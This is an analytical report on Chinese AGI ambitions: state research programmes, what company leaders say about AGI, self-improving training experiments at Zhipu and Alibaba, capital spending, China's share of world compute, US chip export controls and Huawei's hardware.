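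Qian suggests another reason for the enthusiasm. Chinese laboratories are short of advanced chips, but China has plenty of factories and robots. The shortage looks less serious if AGI depends on experience of the physical world, and scientists can sincerely believe that it does even though the belief is convenient.

### 1,024 processors

Public programmes that name AGI have been small where their size is known. The main national AI research programme, a "megaproject" that did not have AGI in its name, was also small. ChinaTalk put its spending at about $300 million, spread across dozens of small research projects. Some of that money may have helped AGI research, but it did not fund a large computing cluster or a central laboratory.

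After the Politburo's 2023 statement, the industry ministry made general AI one of the focus areas in a funding round, alongside humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces and the metaverse. The ministry therefore seems to have seen AGI as one promising technology among several. The general AI projects it described were to set up data centres with 1,024 graphics processors by 2025. That is enough for useful experiments, but leading developers were already using tens of thousands.

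Like Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong announced programmes to pool computing power and data for large models. Some officials showed interest in models that reason about cause and effect, but the detailed plans in all three places mostly covered health care, government services, city management and self-driving cars. Beijing's 2023 document treats existing chatbots as general AI, referring to "large models and other general artificial intelligence technology".

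Since then, officials have put more visible effort into robots and factories. Guangdong and Anhui gained humanoid or embodied robot centres in 2024. In February 2026 Beijing's humanoid robot centre raised more than 700 million yuan ($100 million) from state-backed investors, Baidu and others, according to Caixin's *Beijing Humanoid Robotics Hub Raises $100 Million in First Funding Round* (2026). That is about a third of what the entire megaproject had spent. The industry ministry set up a standards committee for humanoid robots and embodied AI in March. In January 2026, it and other agencies had set targets of 1,000 industrial AI agents and 500 demonstration projects by 2027, as American Affairs reports.

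### Portfolio or scattered grants?

A sceptic could reply that this is ordinary research funding with an ambitious name, since scientists everywhere describe their work in terms that funders like. Zhu himself told CGTN that most company people who talk about AGI use the term to raise money, according to the Geopolitechs transcript. American defence agencies also funded his research for years while he worked at the University of California, Los Angeles, and few people would call those grants an American AGI project. Hannas and colleagues cite a Newsweek report that put the total at $30 million.

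The reply works well for the ministry's data centres and the provincial programmes, but not for BIGAI. This public institute has pursued only AGI for six years, so the term is more than a fashionable label there. The Chinese state does fund research that aims at AGI, and it did so before ChatGPT made the subject popular. It is less clear whether the state runs this research as one effort. It may fund many approaches deliberately, to spread its risk, or it may do so without a plan, because many officials have money to give.

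| | Coordinated portfolio | Scattered grants | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | One office compares the routes and moves money between them | Each funder picks its own projects | No such office is known |
| Tests | Institutes face common tests, and weak routes lose funding | Each institute measures itself | BIGAI has its own test; a national guide grades embodied AI |
| Compute | The state reserves it for the most promising work | Institutes compete with other users | Wuhan's AI centre serves hundreds of companies |
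| Staff | Officials assign people across institutes | Institutes recruit for themselves | Zhu has posts at several institutes, which also recruit their own staff |

Most of the evidence fits scattered grants better than a coordinated programme, although Zhu's several posts and the national guide suggest some coordination. Wu Zhaohui, a senior science official, said in 2024 that China must explore general AI "in multiple ways", but officials can want variety without managing it. American Affairs concludes that the central government has not settled on one approach and tolerates several. A leaked budget could change this assessment, as could a decision to close one institute and give its computers to another.

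A programme's name is a poor guide to whether its research is aimed at AGI. Qian finds that some state-backed laboratories justify AGI research by presenting it as part of AI Plus. In September 2025 the Shanghai Innovation Institute described a system that feeds records of its own work back into its training, and said it had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. The institute called this a "self-evolving closed loop" and explained the work in terms of the state's adoption targets. It did not mention recursive self-improvement, the usual American term for AI that improves itself. The system is closer to what American companies regard as the path to AGI than much of the work that Chinese officials have funded as AGI research.

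## Do Chinese AI companies believe in AGI and try to build it?

Several Chinese founders talk about AGI far more plainly than any official does, though some well-known executives doubt it. Most of the remarks below come from ChinaTalk's April 2025 debate. Kai-Fu Lee's view is from his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, which American Affairs summarises. Yao Shunyu's is from 财经网's *腾讯首席AI科学家姚顺雨：AI将走向多元而非单一路径* (2026) ("Tencent's chief AI scientist Yao Shunyu: AI will take many paths, not one").

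| Leader | Date | View of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek | By April 2025 | "Our destination is AGI" |
| Yang Zhilin, Moonshot AI | By April 2025 | "The only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years" |
| Tang Jie, Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) | By April 2025 | Wants to plan for AGI based on large models and "lead the world" |
| Yan Junjie, MiniMax | By April 2025 | Compares the road to AGI to the Long March |
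| Eddie Wu, Alibaba | Early 2025 | AGI is the company's "ultimate goal" |
| Yao Shunyu, Tencent | June 2026 | Wants to build a long-term AGI organisation in China |
| Robin Li, Baidu | By April 2025 | Today's most powerful AI is "far from AGI" |
| Kai-Fu Lee, 01.AI | 2018 | AGI is decades or centuries away, if it is possible at all |

Only Lee gives a date in these remarks. Yang's ten years is a judgement about what is worth doing, not a forecast. The Long March was the Communist army's gruelling retreat across China in the 1930s, so Yan seems to expect a long and difficult effort. According to American Affairs, the heads of Moonshot and Zhipu intend to reach AGI by scaling up language models. That is the main American method, and Zhu Songchun calls it a dead end.

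Chinese companies seem to have a fairly practical idea of AGI. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* collects the impressions of experts, three of whom attended the Shanghai AI conference in July. One of them, Alvin Wang Graylin, found that Chinese labs define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work", not as something conscious or godlike, and see it as one long-term goal among several (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026). Meeting this human standard would take more than the general-purpose AI that companies already sell. But the definition doesn't imply that whoever gets there first wins everything, so a company can want AGI in this sense and still expect its rivals to have it a few months later.

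### Eddie Wu's road to superintelligence

Alibaba is the largest Chinese company to have made AGI its stated goal. In early 2025 Wu, its chief executive, said that AGI would have more than 80% of human capabilities. He reasoned that because wages make up about half of the world's economic output, achieving AGI would create the world's largest industry. His definition is looser than the usual one, because the rest could include the hardest intellectual work.

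Wu went further in September 2025, at Alibaba's annual technology conference in Hangzhou. According to Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* (2025), he said the goal of AGI was to free people from 80% of routine work, and that superintelligence would produce "super scientists" and "super engineers". TechNode's *Alibaba pitches Qwen as Android of the AI era* (2025) summarises his three stages towards superintelligence, in which AI first acquires general intelligence, then acts autonomously, and finally improves itself. In *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* (2025), Afra, who watched the speech, called it the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously preached superintelligence. Zhang (2025) reported for TMTPost that Wu presented his stages again that November at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen.

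Wu also had a commercial reason to predict superintelligence, because Alibaba sells cloud computing. In the same Hangzhou speech, he promised to spend more than the 380 billion yuan that Alibaba had already committed to AI infrastructure over three years, and predicted that only five or six cloud platforms would dominate worldwide. Customers and investors who believe superintelligence is coming and will need enormous data centres have good reason to choose one of those platforms. Wu may still be sincere, since someone who believed these predictions would probably also want to run a cloud company.

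A year later he put the same ambition in more commercial terms. He told the September 2026 conference that machines do less than 3% of the world's thinking but will eventually do 1,000 times as much as people, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold* (2026). On those figures, machine thinking can still grow tens of thousands of times, so his prediction is also an estimate of the size of Alibaba's market. He also admitted that the products that will define this era don't exist yet, and compared today's AI coding tools to the first uses of electricity for lighting.

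Alibaba was still pursuing superintelligence. Li Xinma reports in *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事* (2026) ("For machine thinking 1,000 times that of humans, Alibaba is preparing to do three things") that the company plans to move towards it with future Qwen models of five to ten trillion parameters.

Jacques Thibodeau, who wrote the LessWrong essay on Trump and superintelligence, has the impression that Chinese companies take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. Alibaba is an obvious exception, at least in its chief executive's speeches. So is Tang, who had told people by early 2025 that Zhipu was researching superintelligence and "superalignment", meaning methods for keeping AI much smarter than people in line with human aims. Graylin's account of the labs fits Thibodeau's impression better. He found that they treat safety mainly as compliance with government rules, and that loss of control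 is largely absent from their priorities. People who thought they were about to build something far more capable than themselves would probably worry more about losing control of it, though many confident American engineers don't worry much about that either.

### Baidu and 01.AI

Robin Li's doubts about AGI go beyond timing. ChinaTalk quotes him as saying that "we don't know how to achieve that level of intelligence yet". Li heads the first large Chinese company to release a chatbot, so it is striking that he did not claim to be on the way to AGI. He said this before the models of 2026, however, and may have changed his mind since.

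Lee's company, 01.AI, went further and retreated from building foundation models, the large general models on which developers base their products. This fits his 2018 argument that after a fundamental breakthrough, the advantage moves from a few elite researchers to an "army of tinkerers" who apply it to different problems. On this view, AI is like electricity, and a company gains more from finding uses for it than from building a better generator. American Affairs describes this as perhaps the most influential Chinese view of AI, in practice and in policy. But Lee already held this view when 01.AI was building foundation models, so the cost of competing with much richer companies may have mattered as much as his philosophy.

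### Tencent and ByteDance

Yao, who is 28 and previously worked at OpenAI, is chief AI scientist at Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat. In June 2026, at his first public Tencent conference, he described three parts of the organisation he wants to build. One trains solid basic models, another turns them into products that benefit people and society, and the third explores new kinds of research. He wants a balance between them, so AGI is the organisation's purpose but not its only work.

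Yao does not seem to be in a hurry. *Tencent's AI chief dismisses lag concerns, says race a 'long-term game'* (Deng, 2026) reports that he expects more "super apps" to follow ChatGPT and the programming tool Claude Code. When the host raised complaints that Tencent had been slow, Yao answered that first attempts always involve detours and that patience matters most. He also thinks a fairly small model that matches larger ones on most tasks may be more valuable in China today. His advice to be patient suggests he does not believe the first company to reach AGI will take all the rewards, though an executive at a company that is behind has an obvious reason to give such advice.

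ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has put its AI work under one executive, Wu Yonghui, according to Sina's *阿里AI大集权，为什么是吴泳铭？* (2026) ("Alibaba centralises AI: why Eddie Wu?"). It is also exploring ways to automate model training. Both show that ByteDance takes advanced AI seriously, but not whether its leaders expect AGI. Automated training would save money even if they didn't.

### A model that trains its successor

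By autumn 2026 much of the industry's talk had moved from AGI to recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps to build a better one. In September researchers from leading Chinese universities and technology companies published "The Last AI Built by Humans", a report that maps out five stages towards recursive self-improvement, according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026). On the business site 虎嗅, *号称人类造的最后一个AI 要来了，刷屏全网的RSI 是什么* (2026) ("The supposed last AI made by humans is coming: what is the RSI all over the internet?") places most current systems at the second or third of five levels, where AI finds ways to improve and decides what experience it needs. At the fifth level, AI could change the method by which it improves.

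Zhipu has made the most definite promise. In September 2026 it told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it would raise about $5 billion, and said what it would do with the money. The filing defines "fully self-training" as a loop in which the next GLM model, Zhipu's main series, trains in environments that the previous one has built. 量子位's *智谱提前剧透GLM-6.0* ("Zhipu gives an early spoiler for GLM-6.0") explains its three parts:

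- **Data.** Models play against each other to produce training material. Programs and other models check it, and people inspect samples.
- **Environments.** Agents collect real tasks, attempt them, write tests for the answers and check that each task has a solution.
- **Infrastructure.** The model helps to improve the software that trains and runs it.

Zhipu already has a small version of the third part. Tang announced in September that an agent based on the company's GLM-5.3 models had spent two weeks improving the software that runs one of them on Chinese-made chips. The system then handled about three times as much work, according to AI普瑞斯's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026) ("Tang Jie posts: Zhipu has achieved the smallest loop of RSI"). In one case, the agent traced a delay across two programming languages and cut the overhead of moving data from more than 30% to less than 1%.

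Tang explained that when the agent got stuck, the problem was rarely writing the code and more often working out why performance had worsened. A 20% fall in speed, for example, doesn't show where the fault is, and a full test took hours. So Zhipu's engineers built quick, narrow tests that showed whether a calculation was correct, where the time went and which option was faster. People still set the goals, designed those tests and reviewed every risky change. Tang wrote that Zhipu was still far from recursive self-improvement but that "the smallest loop" already existed. By November he was also warning that such systems could create new risks for human oversight, according to Li of DIGITIMES.

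Alibaba's example involves more of the training process. Li Xinma reports that Qwen3.8-Max ran for more than a month without human participation. It built its own training process and data, designed experiments, looked for its own faults and completed 33 useful rounds of improvement. The new version scored 45 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index of model ability, up from 40. But Alibaba also used other training techniques, so the five-point gain can't all be credited to self-improvement.

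Chinese technology writers have been fairly sceptical about recursive self-improvement. 字母榜's *智谱要用50亿美元织一张网* (2026) ("Zhipu wants to weave a net with $5 billion") points out that no company claims to have achieved complete self-training. In existing versions, people set the goals and limits, then the AI produces data and trains the next model. The hard part is making each generation better than the last without human guidance, because models tend to overrate their own work and can deteriorate when they train repeatedly on their own output. Qu Ao, a former member of ByteDance's AI research team, told 划重点KeyPoints in *AI巨头集体踩“刹车”，但距离真正的RSI还很遥远* (2026) ("AI giants hit the brakes together, but true RSI is still far off") that recursive self-improvement is a gimmick for now. But he thinks that better programming agents have turned it from a concept into an engineering problem, and that parts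 of the loop now work.

The Chinese companies' current systems are similar in type to American ones. 字母榜 compares Zhipu's work with OpenAI's disclosure that GPT-5.6 Sol could manage the later stages of training a smaller model, Luna, from vague instructions.

### What they do with money and models

Zhipu's filing is better evidence than a speech, because a listed company has to account to investors for how it uses their money. Zhipu will spend about 60% of the September proceeds on the next GLM model, self-training, and computing power for training and running models. Roughly 15% is for business expansion, investments and possible acquisitions, and the other 25% is for working capital and the company's finances. Zhipu expects to spend all the money by the end of June 2028.

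Most of the money goes to models and computing, which supports Tang's claim that AGI is more than a slogan. But the largest share also pays for computers that serve customers, and the filing doesn't separate those from the computers used for research. Zhipu commits to a research method in the filing but doesn't commit to a date for AGI.

Alibaba's spending is just as hard to divide, because the same data centres can train a future superintelligence or rent out computing to a bank. Its capital expenditure rose 75% in a year to about 67.7 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2026, *Beijing Business Today* reports in *云栖搭台 阿里AI等爆款* (2026) ("Alibaba's AI awaits a hit"). The exhibits at the conference where Wu spoke were mostly about business uses. The *Zhejiang Daily*'s *云栖大会，看见AI“智以致用”* (2026) ("At the Apsara Conference, AI put to use") describes a bubble-tea chain, Guming, that uses AI agents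 to teach nearly 10,000 staff how to make new drinks.

DeepSeek seems the least commercial of the large developers. Graylin writes that it has no conventional business model. It is moving into models that handle images and sound as well as text because it considers them necessary for AGI. This is what one would expect if the company means what its founder says, although such models are also useful products.

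Many Chinese companies also publish their models' weights, which is odd if they think AGI will give its first owner a decisive advantage, since they would then want to keep each step secret. Graylin thinks they publish more for commercial than for political reasons. Lab leaders told him that the government had not pressed them to stop, and they described Alibaba's choice to keep some models more closed as a business decision. Wu wants Qwen to be the "Android of the AI era", after the phone software that Google gives away to bring people to its other services. Developers had downloaded Qwen's open models more than three billion times by September 2026, according to the *Zhejiang Daily*, and some of them will presumably pay for Alibaba's cloud.

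But a company can publish its weights and still want AGI. A company that trails its American rivals gives away less by publishing than a leader would, and it gains users, reputation and outside engineers who improve its software. If one of these companies took the lead and then stopped publishing, its leaders would probably have begun to see AGI as a prize only one company can win.

### Recruits and investors

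Zhu Songchun reasonably suspects that people at companies mostly talk about AGI to raise money. A founder who expects AGI can justify years of losses by pointing to the size of the eventual market, which a company that sells chatbots to banks cannot do. Zhipu has raised money three times since it listed in January 2026, so Tang has good reason to sound ambitious.

Talk of AGI can also attract staff. Strong researchers can choose between several laboratories, including American ones that can pay more. A company that makes AGI its purpose in effect promises them interesting research and some protection from quarterly product targets. Yao gave a similar reason for joining Tencent, which he said runs on trust instead of metrics. His public commitment to a long-term AGI organisation may now help Tencent recruit others.

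But AGI was not always a good sales pitch in China. About a year before the 2025 debate, the prominent investor Allen Zhu dismissed believers in AGI as "delusional". Liang complained that Chinese investors wanted quick returns and hesitated to support real innovation. His company relied at the time on money from its parent, a hedge fund, so he had little to gain from impressing investors. Fundraising therefore better explains talk of AGI from a listed company in 2026 than from DeepSeek before its success. Liang may still have talked about AGI to attract researchers.

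American founders have the same incentives, usually with more money at stake. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has said that GPT-6 Astra reached the threshold of AGI. 虎嗅 argues that warnings of danger from OpenAI and Anthropic also serve their business, because only the largest companies can afford the safety checks they recommend, and because the two companies present more powerful AI as the defence against dangerous AI. 虎嗅 is equally suspicious of Jensen Huang, who rejects the warnings and whose company, Nvidia, sells AI chips.

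Company speeches about AGI may be true, but they are weak evidence because the speakers have an incentive to make such claims. This applies equally to American and Chinese companies. Spending and research suggest that Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu are fairly serious about AGI, but are much weaker evidence of whether they expect it soon or think of it as a race.

### Yao Shunyu and the Party secretary

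Chinese officials know about these ambitions and apparently tolerate them. In March 2026 Luo Fuli, who leads AI model development at the electronics company Xiaomi, told a state-backed forum in Beijing that "self-evolution" would be AI's biggest trend over the next year. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported that her audience included major policymakers. The local government helps host the Alibaba conference where Wu talks about superintelligence. The *Zhejiang Daily*, the provincial Party newspaper, wrote that Qwen's self-improvement opened new possibilities for exploring superintelligence.

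Officials can welcome AI companies without agreeing with them on whether AGI is the goal. On 8 October 2026 Huang Kunming, the Party secretary of Guangdong, visited Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen, where Yao sat beside the company's chairman, Pony Ma. The province wanted help with manufacturing, according to ChinaTechNews' *Guangdong Bets Big on Industrial AI* (2026). Its officials see Guangdong's factories as a place to test and use AI. Tencent can sell them industrial software and spend some of the income on Yao's research.

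A national project in a country with strong private companies might look like this, with the state supplying electricity, land and friendly officials while the companies do the research. The Manhattan Project also used private firms, but the US Army gave DuPont its task, whereas Liang, Wu and Yao describe AGI as a goal of their own or of their companies. The companies may even be influencing the state. Qian saw top leaders starting to listen to scientists and companies, who may have helped bring about the clause on general AI in the Five-Year Plan.

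The companies' ambitions show that a Chinese laboratory can pursue AGI without an order from Beijing, though they don't rule out a secret government project or a later decision to take over work that private firms began. The companies can also stop, as Lee did when he took 01.AI out of the competition to build foundation models. A factory director in the 1960s could not have left the bomb programme just because he preferred a different line of business.

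## How far behind are Chinese labs in money and compute, and why?

Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu say they want AGI, but they have much less money and computing power than OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The reason for the gap matters more here than its size, because low spending is poor evidence of what Chinese companies believe if they can't get enough chips. If they could get the chips and choose not to, they probably don't expect AGI soon.

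### Capital spending in 2026

The rating agency Moody's expects capital expenditure by China's leading technology companies to reach about $140 billion in 2026, up from $65 billion in 2025, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*. It expects six large American companies to spend more than $785 billion, between five and six times as much. Capital expenditure is money spent on lasting assets, which for these companies now means mostly chips and data centres.

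Figures for single companies are harder to compare, because some are plans for a year and others are actual spending over a few months. Angelo (2026), in Fortune, collected the February plans of Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. GMT8 Press' *Tencent and Alibaba Accelerate AI Spending* gives Microsoft's plan, and Asia Tech Review's *ByteDance hikes its AI spending to $70 billion in 2026* gives ByteDance's.

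| Company | Capital spending | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | Plan for 2026 |
| Microsoft | $190 billion | Annual plan |
| Alphabet (Google) | Nearly $185 billion | Plan for 2026 |
| Meta | $115 billion to $135 billion | Plan for 2026 |
| ByteDance | Up to $70 billion | Reported plan for 2026 |
| Alibaba | About $18 billion | Actual, April to September 2026 |
| Tencent | About $8 billion | Actual, April to June 2026 |

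Amazon plans to spend more than China's leading technology companies combined. ByteDance accounts for up to half of the Chinese total, which it can afford because it made a profit of about $50 billion last year.

A dollar buys different amounts of computing in China and the United States. Moody's notes that land, labour, construction and cooling all cost less in China, and that local governments add subsidies, tax breaks and cheap access to green energy. Most of this help doesn't appear in the companies' accounts. But chips usually cost more than the building that houses them, and Chinese buyers get less computing for their money when they buy chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimates that Nvidia's B300 does about 3.4 times as many calculations per dollar as Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950DT, assuming prices of $40,000 for the B300 and $20,000 for the Ascend.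 The two chips fetch data from memory at about the same rate per dollar, which often matters more for running a finished model than for training one.

Capital spending also excludes the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, because rent is an operating expense. Amazon's total includes warehouses, and some of the increase in both countries is inflation. Microsoft, for example, set aside $25 billion of its budget to cover higher component prices.

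### What became of two big pledges

In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend more than 380 billion yuan (then worth $52.4 billion) on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years, more than its capital spending over the previous ten. The Skeptic in ChinaTalk's debate calculated that this averaged about $17.5 billion a year. Amazon spent $77.8 billion in 2024 alone, Microsoft $75.6 billion and Google $52.6 billion.

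Alibaba has since spent much faster than it promised. Rao Fuying (饶富英, 2026) reports in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* ("Alibaba's third-quarter capital spending reaches 50.477 billion yuan") that Alibaba spent more than 118 billion yuan in two quarters, nearly as much as the pledge implied for a whole year. In August 2026 it raised HK$80 billion, about $10 billion, by selling new shares to pay for AI. Amazon's lead has still grown. At its recent pace Alibaba spends about $35 billion a year, while Amazon plans to spend $200 billion, which is nearly six times as much, up from a little over four times.

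On 19 November 2026, Alibaba's Eddie Wu told investors that computing policies were changing around the world and that the company might lower its long-term target for computing capacity and its total investment. He still expected spending to peak in 2027 and the first half of 2028.

In January 2025, the state-owned Bank of China pledged one trillion yuan (about $140 billion) over five years, or about $28 billion a year. It announced the pledge in front of officials from the main economic ministries and executives from Huawei, Tencent and Baidu. OpenAI and its partners were then planning to spend $100 billion a year on Stargate, their data-centre project. The bank's money was also for the whole AI industry, including robots, new materials, biomanufacturing and low-flying aircraft. Much of it would come as loans, bonds, insurance and leasing, and state banks tend to prefer lending to safe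 borrowers over funding speculative research.

The bank's progress is harder to track than Alibaba's. Alibaba is a listed company and reports its capital spending every quarter, but outsiders can't easily tell which of the bank's loans reached companies that train frontier models, or which loans it would have made anyway. The pledge also matters less now that companies' own budgets have grown. Moody's figure for China's leading technology companies in 2026 is five times the bank's yearly average.

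Both sums were real commitments. Alibaba's was mostly for a cloud business with paying customers and the Bank of China's was industrial credit, so neither was a budget for AGI.

### Zhipu's $5 billion and Anthropic's $81 billion

According to ChinaTalk, no major Chinese AI start-up had a valuation above $3.3 billion in early 2025, while investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion and Anthropic at $61.5 billion. Alibaba had invested about $1 billion in Moonshot, compared with Microsoft's $14 billion investment in OpenAI.

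Those valuations are now far out of date. Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and *Chinese AI models are popular. But can they make money?* reports that their share prices then soared. American valuations rose too. Anthropic raised about $81 billion in a share sale in November 2026, and the Associated Press put the company's value after the first day of trading at roughly $1.75 trillion. Zhipu had raised about $5 billion in a share sale two months earlier, which was large for a Chinese start-up but about one-sixteenth of what Anthropic raised.

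The gap also shows in company spending. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Alibaba's capital spending that quarter was about $7.5 billion across all its businesses, including shopping, delivery and cloud. The share of Zhipu's $5 billion meant for models and computing would cover about four weeks of Anthropic's spending at its third-quarter rate.

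Market values are a poor guide to research budgets because they reflect what investors expect a company to earn, and the AI laboratories inside ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have no share price of their own. Chinese salaries are lower, so a research budget goes further, but Chinese companies have less income to pay for research. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese customers pay for video generation but very little for text assistants, so the laboratories increasingly depend on customers abroad.

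### 5%, 10% or 14% of the world's compute

Analysts compare different chips by converting them into "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100s (which went on sale in 2022) that could do as many calculations per second. China's share of the world's AI compute depends on which chips count as China's.

| What counts as China's | Share | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that Chinese companies owned legally at the end of 2025 | Just over 5% | Smuggled chips, chips rented abroad, smaller Chinese makers |
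| Chips that have ended up in China since 2022 | About 10% | Chips rented abroad |
| All chips that Chinese users can reach | About 14% | Chips that have broken down |

The lowest figure comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which estimates that five American companies account for more than 70% of the total, and Google alone for about a quarter. The middle figure, 72% for the United States, comes from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs records and data on Chinese production.

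The highest figure comes from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which tried to count every chip China could use. It estimated a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, out of some 20 million worldwide. About one million of these were in data centres abroad. The rest were Chinese-made chips (900,000), chips bought legally from foreign companies (roughly 460,000) and smuggled chips (450,000). A second writer worked backwards from the compute China would need to train and run its models, and reached nearly the same total. This agreement gives the estimate some support, but ChinaTalk's own range runs from 1.8 million to 4.8 million, or 9% to 24% of the world's compute.

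Smuggled chips are the hardest part of China's computing power to count. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Part of its evidence is that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat figures for Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds because little information is public.

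The gap between China and America looks smaller when compute is measured by the electricity it uses. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* calculates from Epoch's ownership data that China has about 11% of AI compute in gigawatts. This is twice its share of calculations, because its chips do less with the same power. The International Energy Agency puts China's data centres at 28 gigawatts and America's at 52, but those totals cover all data centres, not just those used for AI.

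### How the export controls work

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sets technical limits for chips. Companies need a licence to export chips that exceed these limits to China, even chips made abroad with American technology. Other rules restrict the machines and specialised memory that China needs to make its own advanced chips.

Nvidia at first designed chips for China that stayed within the limits. The rules of October 2022 covered chips that were fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia sold China the H800, which was about as fast as the H100 at arithmetic but had slower connections. Washington banned the H800 in October 2023. Nvidia then offered the H20, which had about 15% of the arithmetic power of its best chip of that generation but enough memory bandwidth to be useful for running models. Sales of the H20 stopped in April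 2025.

The second Trump administration then tightened some export controls and loosened others. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that from January 2026 officials would consider exports to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of refusing nearly all of them. Exporters had to certify that American customers would still have enough chips. The Institute for Progress, a Washington research group, estimated that the change could let up to one million chips into China, with about four times the computing power of the chips China could make that year.

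Actual sales were much smaller. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in one quarter, probably tens of thousands, and said in November that it had stopped shipping them. Beijing also limited purchases of foreign chips, so American policy was not the only obstacle.

In May 2026 the Commerce Department confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies also need licences to buy advanced chips, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A Chinese company therefore couldn't freely buy these chips through an office in Singapore, but it could still rent them from someone else's data centre there. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American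 AI* that the House of Representatives had passed a bill to close this gap.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers such rentals, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes. Suppliers need a licence for chips they know will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides companies headquartered in China with computing power above a set limit. The limit equals roughly 760 H100s, far too few to train a frontier model. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need one too. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, according to Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026), so ByteDance may still be able to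 use rented chips to choose videos for its users.

### 8,192 chips in one machine

Huawei tries to make up for its weak chips by connecting more of them. The Ascend 950DT does about half as many calculations per second as Nvidia's H100, which is four years older. But Huawei's CloudMatrix system links 384 chips so they can share work at high speed, while Nvidia's comparable rack links 72. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, Huawei showed the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which links up to 8,192 chips and is due in full form by the end of the year.

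These machines suit "mixture-of-experts" models, a popular way of saving computation. These models use only some of their parameters on each piece of text, so even a very large one needs much less arithmetic, but the chips must exchange data constantly. Paul Triolo, one of Graylin's co-authors, expects the new system to be especially useful for training such models. Graylin thinks Huawei's approach is expensive but workable for training, and less effective at lowering the cost of answering users.

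Huawei can't build enough of these systems to close the gap. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's output would be equivalent to 23 million. The main shortage is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. Huawei has relied on stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory, and Chinese factories are only starting to make their own. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

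The software for Chinese chips is another problem. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programs that developers use with these chips as unstable and poorly documented. Engineers can work around this, as Zhipu's did when their agent tripled the output of a system running on Chinese chips, but doing so takes skilled people away from research. Zhipu has also trained a version of its GLM-5.2 model on Huawei chips. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines.

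Chinese labs still do most of their frontier training on Nvidia's newer chips outside China, according to the people Graylin spoke to in Shanghai. Triolo mentions allegations that Moonshot used such chips in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese companies could train large models abroad, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. Graylin's account is more convincing, because the chips mostly exchange data with each other inside the same building during training, and it matters little if progress reports reach a researcher in Beijing a fraction of a second later.

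Graylin says Chinese labs have learned to manage their shortage of compute. But he spoke to them in July, four months before the US government restricted the offshore compute rentals that many of them depended on.

### Is anyone pooling the chips?

China's national computing network grew out of "Eastern Data, Western Computing", a 2022 programme to put data centres in the west of the country. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that a year later China had 14 national supercomputing centres and 633 large data centres. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites official figures that put the country's AI computing capacity at 788 exaflops by June 2025. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second, and 788 exaflops equals about 800,000 H100s at the same level of precision.

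The network can send a hospital's image analysis to a half-empty centre in another province, but it can't easily combine scattered centres to train one frontier model. A government that wanted to train the world's best model would put its chips in one place or a few.

The central government has not committed to building very large computing clusters. The Five-Year Plan only told officials to study whether to build them, and a state that wanted AGI by 2030 would hardly have left that undecided.

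Companies have gone further. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, inside one of the eight national hubs, has computing power equal to about 81,000 H100s and cost an estimated $6.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. It probably contains more than 100,000 Huawei chips, which are weaker than H100s. The claim by ChinaTalk's Skeptic in early 2025 that nobody in China was building on that scale is no longer true. But Horinger has only 7% of the capacity of the largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2, and Huawei may divide that capacity among many customers.

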